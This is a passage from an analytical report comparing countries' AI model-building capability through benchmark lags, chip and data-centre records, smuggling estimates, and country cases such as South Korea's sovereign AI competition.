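These lags grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. Lags at release show no steady trend: they were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 175 for Ergo.

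Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by four months, or 8 ECI points, from January to May 2026. This isn't directly comparable with Raschka's figures, because Raschka counts from the first time a closed model reached a given score, while Epoch AI counts from the last time that score was still the best. If a closed model scored 150 in January, a better one replaced it in April, and an open-weight model scored 150 in June, Raschka would count five months and Epoch AI would count two. Epoch AI also counted an open-weight model as having caught up if there was at least a 5% chance that it was the better one. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

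The lag also varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but well short of the strongest closed American models.

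Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The test has only 60 photos, so it's weak evidence on its own.

Chinese models have led on particular skills, but that does not show that they lead overall. Claims that China has caught up often rely on the tests where its models do best. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, and pointed to its first place in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the model second on one general index and third on another. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot AI, chose and published.

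### The best models from other countries

Scores for models from other countries are much harder to find. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, gives detailed figures for eleven models, each from a different developer. Five developers are Chinese, four are American, one is French and one is Emirati.

| Country | Best model listed | Progress Index | Points behind the leader | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
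|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 368 | 0 | None |
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 31 | 3 months |
| United States (open-weight) | Amazon Ergo | 323 | 45 | 6 months |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 311 | 57 | At least 6 months |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon | 291 | 77 | At least 6 months |
| South Korea, Canada, Japan | None among the eleven | – | – | – |

The lags for France and the Emirates are minimums. Closed American models had reached 323 by early June 2026, so they must have reached 311 and 291 by then, and probably earlier.

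Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo both have about 1.1 trillion parameters and use 52 to 55 billion of them for each token. The French model scores 12 points lower, so model size can't explain the difference. K2 Horizon, from the Emirati Institute of Foundation Models, is about a third their size. It scores slightly lower than a model from the American start-up Reflection but higher than Nvidia's much smaller Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so being American doesn't put a developer at the frontier.

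By May 2025, France was already at least three months behind the United States and China. Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on the ECI when it came out that month, while o3-mini, at 141, and DeepSeek-R1, at 139, had both come out in January. The error range for Mistral's score was unusually wide, though, from 125 to 136.

South Korea, Canada and Japan could be missing from the comparison because their models score lower or because their developers keep the best ones closed. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk about Artificial Analysis' results, names South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as the notable contributors after the United States and China. Axios names Canada's Command A+ models from Cohere, South Korea's HyperCLOVA X from Naver and Japan's PLaMo from Preferred Networks as leading models, but gives no scores.

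Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* combines France, the United Kingdom and Germany into one entry, so it can't be used to compare them with each other. It also uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that is too old to distinguish between today's leaders. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* uses different benchmarks for each period to deal with this problem.

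The number of countries at the frontier therefore depends on how far behind the best public model a country can be and still count. Only the United States has the best public model. A limit of four months adds China, and every other country in the table would need a limit of at least six months.

### What the scores leave out

The tests measure some skills far more than others. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* lists nine tests in its main Intelligence Index, which is separate from the Progress Index. Three involve programming or working at a computer's command line, and most of the others cover office tasks, physics or expert knowledge. None tests Korean, Japanese or Arabic. Naver optimises HyperCLOVA X for the Korean market, and the Emirati developers of the Falcon models have concentrated on Arabic. A model built for speakers of one language could get a mediocre score even if it were the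 best one for them.

A model's score can also change when the test is updated, even if the model stays the same. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October 2026, three points behind the leader. By December, after Artificial Analysis had updated the index, the same model scored 47. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Newer American models may account for some of the wider gap, but the drop in Kimi's own score must come from the update.

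Models from smaller builder countries may not have been tested at all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Epoch prioritizes frontier models, so coverage is patchier for models trained with less than about 10^25 FLOP. Nearly all known models from outside the United States and China are below that level.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why published scores probably understate the American lead. Leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, and the index can't rank a model without public results. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, includes one comparison in which Kimi K2.5 was ten months behind.

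A high score doesn't show that a country trained the model from scratch. According to Axios, the Japanese company Sakana AI claims that its Fugu Ultra performs at the level of Anthropic's Mythos. But Fugu Ultra uses American developers' models as interchangeable parts, so its results are weak evidence that Japan can train such a model.

The same doubt applies to some Chinese scores. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks Moonshot's Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to explain its performance, and Interconnects judges that copying contributed relatively little at most. Ball works for a competitor and has no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot AI, so this is fairly good evidence that China got near the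 frontier mostly through its own work.

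## What chip and data-centre records show about who can build

Developers train large models on specialised processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Records of where those chips go don't by themselves show which countries can build large models, because a chip can be in one country while its owner and user are in two others.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2025). They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China. Customs records would place those chips in Malaysia, and a register of owners would list whichever company had bought them, but neither would show that a Chinese developer was using them.

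The same split appears in the rest of the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one position, while activity on Vietnamese territory accounts for four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activity is enough to show that a government has control.

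### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

These estimates come from a database of chip imports that Epoch AI introduced in October 2026 and updated in November. The database uses customs records, which can trace most of the world's supply from Taiwan, where factories package nearly all advanced AI chips. Chips that a country both makes and uses never cross a border, so Epoch AI adds estimates of domestic production.

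Raw trade statistics would give a very different ranking. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports of processors at $304 billion in 2023, with more than half going to Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea. Hong Kong leads because it re-exports chips. The customs codes are also too broad to separate AI chips from the processors in ordinary computers, as World Trade Atlas points out.

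The American share of the world's AI computing power is still growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the database, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18% of the world total, but many of its chips are less powerful models. If the two Chinese shares cover the same period, the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

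By July 2026, Epoch AI's survey of data centres had identified more than 60 very large AI sites that were operating or under construction, only three of them in China. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that these sites had the capacity of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 27% of the world's AI compute. The survey can show that a country has a very large site, but because it misses almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute, a country's absence from it is weak evidence that the country has none.

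A May 2025 survey of computing clusters found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%. Epoch AI says Germany, Japan and France play marginal roles, although all three had been leaders in scientific supercomputing. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same kind of data and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its clusters.

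### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates how many AI chips exist by combining manufacturers' earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. A second dataset assigns the chips to their owners and converts each type into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. This measure is crude because a chip's usefulness also depends on the job.

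Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A similar share of compute, 72%, is located in the United States, but the two figures cover different chips because the five companies own many chips abroad and other American companies own chips in the United States. One of those other companies, xAI, had roughly 3% of the world total.

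Chip ownership doesn't show who trains models. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, is Amazon's partner in a very large cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana. Oracle is among the five biggest chip owners, but none of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025 as trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was Oracle's.

### Why China's share is uncertain

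Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is half the share in the import database and a third of that in the cluster survey. The ownership estimate is lower partly because it leaves out smuggled chips.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (90% interval), with a median of 660,000.

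Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. Two cases account for most of them. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, and Bloomberg reported that tens of thousands of chips seemed to be missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI discounts the allegations that may be false or overstated, then scales up the remainder to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the total, with 25% as the middle value. This gives a median estimate of 530,000.

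The second method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got a median of 700,000 chips.

The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring. But the assumptions about detection and sales are guesses, and they affect the results more than the documented cases do. Agreement with other studies adds little support because the estimates are not independent. The think tank CNAS estimated about 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk built on that estimate to reach a total of 452,000 by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI took its method for counting sellers from CNAS.

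Trade records give a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of price to compute, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the difference could have a cause other than smuggling, because importers often record where goods were made and exporters record where they are going next. Servers that went from Malaysia to China through a third place could then appear in only one country's figures for this trade.

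The shipments that investigators can trace individually are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025, out of roughly 22 million worldwide. That count excludes smuggled chips, which increase China's share.

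| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | China's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 5% |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 8–9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 13% |

In the last case, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Even so, China would have less than a fifth of the compute that the five American companies own.

China's own chip production is uncertain too, but it is far smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei produced twice as much as forecast in 2026, Nvidia would still produce more than twelve times as much. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's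 largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese developers have long depended on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

Legal imports could change China's share faster than Huawei can. The American think tank IFP estimated that a new US export rule could allow up to a million chips into China, mostly Nvidia H200s. They would provide about four times the compute China could make itself in a year. But the Chinese government also has to agree. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the stockpile holds nearly as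 much compute as the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

### The Oxford survey of cloud data centres

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, University of Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) checked every region where the world's largest cloud companies operate data centres to find out which countries have AI chips for rent. They sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips for rent. TIME reported that this first census found chips in 30 countries.

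The follow-up paper, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, covers where the chips are, which country's companies own the data centres and who makes the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the paper's count as 33 countries, 24 with hardware for training models and nine with hardware only for running them. Brazil is the only South American country on the list, and South Africa is the only African one. The often-repeated figure of 32 countries comes from news coverage of the paper, such as The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

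The paper counts 132 cloud regions with AI chips, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. A region counts once however many chips it has, so the three can have similar counts but very different amounts of computing power. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than the cluster at New Carlisle.

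Ownership of the cloud regions is also lopsided. American companies run 87 of them, according to The Decoder, and at least 61 of those must be abroad because the United States has only 26. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that American and Chinese companies together operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

The survey covers only public clouds, not government supercomputers or the clusters that companies build for themselves, so a country missing from it could still have plenty of chips. The survey is better evidence of what a start-up or a university can rent nearby. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* gives the example of Qhala, a Kenyan company that develops language models in African languages and has to rent servers far away.

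### How many chips a large training run needs

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its chips and running time, and the same formula, rearranged, gives the number of chips a run needs:

chips × days = training compute ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, takes about 290,000 chip-days on H100s. A developer could use 2,900 chips for 100 days or 9,600 chips for 30 days. This estimate assumes 40% utilisation, meaning that each chip reaches 40% of its peak speed in practice. An H100's peak is about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10^14 a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day.

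The run takes 390,000 chip-days at 30% utilisation and 230,000 at 50%. Changing the threshold affects the total far more.

| Training run | Chip-days | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2,900 | 29 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 2,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP) | 27 million | 270,000 |

Training a model at the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, takes fewer than 32 chips, the number in four ordinary eight-chip servers. A shortage of chips is therefore seldom the only reason a country has no model above that threshold.

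A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 H100-equivalents, or one in every 7,600 of those that existed at the end of 2025. The United States and China could each have enough chips for hundreds of such runs at once. Germany, France and Japan very probably have enough for one, since a thousandth of the world's compute would be 22,000 H100-equivalents, more than seven times what a run needs. Malaysia could too, since Nvidia counted about 86,000 of its processors at Megaspeed's sites, 30 times the number needed even if each were no better than an H100.

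The other countries with training hardware in the Oxford survey are possible suppliers, but a count of cloud regions doesn't show whether any of these countries has 2,900 chips in one place. The chips constantly exchange results during training, so they have to sit close together with very fast connections. They also have to be free for three months, plus extra time for tests and failed runs, and other customers may already have booked them.

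Even with these limits, more countries have the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP than have built a model that size. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of only four countries that had built one, and neither Germany nor Japan was among them. For a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, the supply of chips becomes the obstacle. Training one would take more than a tenth of the compute that China probably had at the end of 2025, running for over three months.

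### Hosts that don't build and builders that don't host

Malaysia, Brazil and South Africa all host AI chips, but none was among the 19 countries with a model above 10^23 FLOP in August 2026. Malaysia stands out because it has so many chips. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

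A country may not know who is using the chips it hosts. In December 2026, Malaysia asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling to enforce new rules because they lacked proper records of the customers (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026).

South Korea and Australia, by contrast, are both among the 19 builders, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in either country in June 2026. Developers in the two countries may have rented chips abroad, or used clusters too small or too private to be publicly known. A survey of giant data centres would show almost no sign of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP.

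China is the clearest case of a country building models with chips abroad. Chinese customers use foreign cloud services, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch AI published its estimate of chip smuggling in April 2026. The estimate excludes those services. China can therefore do more training than any count of the chips on its territory suggests, although nobody has a good estimate of how much more.

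Developers who rent computing power abroad can lose access when another government changes its rules. In November 2026 the United States moved to tighten limits on advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, to close what CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) calls a loophole used by Chinese firms. Host countries were also at risk. Bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled.

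## Country cases outside the United States and China

Developers' papers and model cards contain information that chip records lack. They usually give a model's parameter count and often the number of training tokens, and some also name the chips and the funder. Anyone can use the parameter and token counts to estimate training compute with the usual formula, counting only the active parameters.

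South Korea has the most detailed public record of any country outside the United States and China because its government made developers compete openly for state support.

### South Korea's competition

In June 2025, the South Korean government announced a project to build AI models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign laboratory. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, compare it to a tournament. The state gives each team chips, data and help with hiring, judges the models about every six months, then drops the weakest team and moves its resources to the others. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

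Fifteen groups applied, and ten passed a document review. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose the five led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It turned down Kakao, KT, Motif Technologies, Konan Technology and the university KAIST, as The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported.

For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and shared them among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data for all the teams to use, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts bought from Korean companies. It also gave each team about $2 million to buy its own data. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) is consistent with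 this account, since it acknowledges support from separate state programmes for chips, data and the recruitment of foreign talent.

The Korea Times (2025) put the South Korean government's investment at around 200 billion won ($136 million) when the five teams showed their first models in December 2025. Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million. Both sums are small by the standards of American developers.

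On 15 January 2026 the ministry ranked LG first and cut two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported. The original plan was to cut only one. NC AI finished last, but the ministry cut Naver Cloud because it decided the model wasn't fully Naver's own.

### The dispute over training from scratch

Naver's model could handle images and sound as well as text because it used encoders, separate networks that turn pictures, video or speech into numbers the language model can use. According to DigitalToday, Naver took its vision encoder from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model family.

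Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung explained the decision in a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*. He said each team had to start with fresh weights and train them itself. Ryu accepted that developers often use outside encoders, but objected that Naver had left the borrowed encoder's weights unchanged. After the judging was over, Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. Kan and colleagues say the rules on open-source components had been unclear, and that the government settled them only after the teams had submitted their models.

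Upstage faced a more serious accusation. On 1 January 2026, the head of a rival start-up claimed that its Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that the evidence was a 96.8% similarity in parts of the two models' "LayerNorm" parameters, which rescale the signals inside a network. These parameters are a tiny fraction of the total, and developers normally start all of them at the same value, so they can easily be similar in unrelated models. Upstage opened its training records at a public session the next day, and the accuser later apologised.

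The ministry had said that fine-tuning a foreign model didn't count as developing a Korean one. After complaints that the rule was too vague, a senior official told The Asia Business Daily, in *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*, that teams could use open models if they clearly showed their own development abilities, including in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The ministry also promised to give higher scores to teams that did more of the training themselves.

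A sliding scale works better than a yes-or-no rule, because the teams' second-round models drew on other people's work to different degrees. Upstage copied about 2.3% of the starting weights of its next model, Solar Open 2, from Solar Open 1 and set the rest at random, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The strictest definition of training from scratch requires every weight to start at random, so Solar Open 2 doesn't meet it. But the copied weights were Upstage's own, so the model doesn't depend on a foreign developer's training.

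Upstage says the copied weights saved a lot of training. In a test, a slightly smaller model that started with copied weights reached a given error level after 12.6 billion tokens, compared with 21.5 billion from a random start. The saving may matter much less over a full run, since 21.5 billion tokens is under 0.2% of the 12 trillion used to train Solar Open 2.

A model can also be trained from scratch and still rely on foreign research and data. SK Telecom describes its A.X K2 that way, but the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits DeepSeek for the method that lets the model skip most of a long text when it looks something up, and Nvidia for the largest share of its English web data. SK Telecom generated some of its other training text with "stronger open-source models" as well as its own. The ministry's test covers who trained the weights, but mostly not where the methods and training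 data came from.

### How large the Korean models are

Motif Technologies, one of the groups turned down in 2025, won an extra contest for the vacant place. DigitalToday reported that it worked from February to July 2026, while the other three teams had started in January. By August, all four teams had new models ready for the second round.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Intelligence Index |
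|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 314 billion (13.2 billion) | 12.5 trillion | 9.9 × 10^23 | 47 |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | 250 billion (15 billion) | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 37 |
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | 688 billion (33 billion) | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 35 |
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion (37 billion) | – | Above 10^24 if it used over 4.5 trillion tokens | 31 |

The parameter and token counts come from the developers, in sources including *Motif 3* (2026) and LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE 2.0*. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports the scores, which are from Artificial Analysis's index.

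SK Telecom also disclosed enough about its hardware to check the estimate for A.X K2. It planned to train for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200s, or about 36,000 chip-days. A B200 can do roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so an estimated total of 1.7 × 10^24 operations means the chips averaged about 24% of their peak speed. That is a bit below the usual range but believable for a model of this type. SK Telecom collected about 16.2 trillion tokens of text and trained on the half it judged most useful, because it lacked the chips and time for the rest.

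LG AI Research calls K-EXAONE 2.0 the largest model developed in South Korea so far, but it had the lowest score of the four. Kan and colleagues note that the two start-ups, Motif and Upstage, beat much larger companies with models less than half the size. They report that Motif had fewer than 30 employees, had raised $17 million and had 768 B200 GPUs. They estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, would cost about $15 million at current prices.

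### Why the ministry cut the model with the best score

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. At the same briefing it said that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the Intelligence Index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

Both could be true because the total score combined benchmarks (40 marks), expert reviews (35) and user tests (25). *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han, 2026) gives Motif's marks, and Lee gives the average for all four teams.

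| Category | Maximum | Motif | Average of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 22.5 |
| Expert review | 35 | 27.1 | 28.8 |
| User tests | 25 | 14.1 | 17.6 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

The Intelligence Index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark marks, and the ministry divided each score by four. Motif's 47 points became 11.75 marks and LG's 31 became 7.75, so a very large difference in capability was worth only four marks, while the best and worst teams in user tests were five marks apart. If the ministry had given the best model all 25 marks and scaled the others to match, Motif would have made up most of the four marks by which it trailed the average of its three rivals.

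Ryu said that Motif did somewhat worse on usability and applicability. Kan and colleagues find the result baffling. They say the user tests weren't blind, so testers may have favoured famous companies. They also say that ten outside experts graded the teams on loosely defined qualities such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact". LG and SK Telecom can show a large customer base more easily than a start-up can. Motif objected to the result and asked the ministry to publish detailed scores and criteria.

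Korean academics disagreed about what the contest should measure. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), several said the ministry should rely less on any single benchmark. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using foreign indexes only as a pass mark or for 20–30% of the total score, arguing that a higher weight would mean spending the national budget on climbing a foreign leaderboard. Lee also wanted usability judged by measures that others could check, such as response time and running cost.

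The case for cutting Motif would be stronger if the ministry had used measures like those. A model for Korean offices and factories needs more than a good benchmark score, and a team can tune its model to a known test. But the ministry gave 60 marks to judgements that outsiders can't reproduce, in a contest whose stated goal was to approach the world's best models.

None of the four was close to the 95% target. In October 2026 the leading model scored 58 on the Intelligence Index. If the index hadn't changed since August, Motif 3 reached 81% of that score and LG's model 53%. Ryu had said in January that some teams already matched or beat their target models, but each team had chosen its own target model.

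### South Korea's second programme

Within weeks, the ministry began to doubt the design of its competition. Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the evaluation system lagged behind global standards, and by late September Korean media were reporting that the final round might not happen. Officials then decided to run two programmes. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, the competition will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, and a separate programme to build a frontier model will start in March.

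Ryu linked the change to events in the United States. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model but gave access only to selected organisations, through a security programme called Project Glasswing. Ryu attributed the restriction to the American government, although the decision was Anthropic's, and recalled that South Korea had struggled to join the programme. According to NewsTomato's *독파모·프론티어 AI 양방향 추진* (2026), Ryu said this had led officials to ask whether the existing project was enough. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon objected that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began.

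The new programme has a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), about ten times the competition's. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data, and that companies must match the state's investment. Even if a Vera Rubin were no faster than an H100, 10,000 of them running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would provide 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 20 times the compute of A.X K2 and above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

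Ryu told 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, and that the state hoped to come close to China's best open models. Companies and experts had advised the ministry that giving each team 1,000 chips spread its resources too thinly. The ministry hasn't decided who will run the programme or whether to allow foreign investment. Start-ups will be able to apply, so Motif could return.

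### France and Canada

France has Europe's strongest developer, Mistral AI, which has been funded mostly by private investors. Founded in Paris in 2023, the company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The French state investment bank Bpifrance holds a smaller stake. Mistral said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. The model has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Its successor, Mistral Large 4, has about 1.1 trillion parameters.

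Mistral doesn't usually disclose how many tokens it trains on, but 3,000 H200s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about ten days at 40% of their peak speed. France would therefore stay on a list of builders under almost any reasonable rule.

Canada's main developer is Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Its Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters, all of them active. Training on 1.5 trillion tokens, a small amount for a model of that size and date, would have taken it past 10^24 FLOP. Cohere's money comes mainly from private investors, but in December 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million towards computing power.

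Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, makes it harder to say which country should be credited with a model. Germany is on the list of countries with a model above 10^23 FLOP, and Aleph Alpha was for years its best-known language model developer. But the company's Pharia-1, from 2024, had only about 7 billion parameters and would have needed 24 trillion training tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP. If German engineers now help train a much larger Cohere model, a count by headquarters would credit only Canada, while a count by researchers' affiliations could credit both countries. Neither count would show whether German customers had more control over the model than before.

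### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon-180B from scratch and released it in September 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The institute rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s from Amazon's cloud, so it depended on American companies for both the chips and the data centre.

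A second state-backed developer, the Institute of Foundation Models, belongs to a university in Abu Dhabi and also has laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley. It makes K2 Horizon, the Emirati model with the best recent test results. It has also released adapted models under similar names, so not every K2 model is Emirati from the start. For example, it built K2 Think (September 2025) by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B.

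Saudi Arabia's place among the countries that build large AI models depends heavily on a company announcement. In March 2024 the state oil company Aramco said that its Metabrain model had 250 billion parameters and had trained on seven trillion "data points". If these are tokens, the formula gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. But Aramco hasn't released the weights, so outsiders can't test the model or check that the company trained it from scratch.

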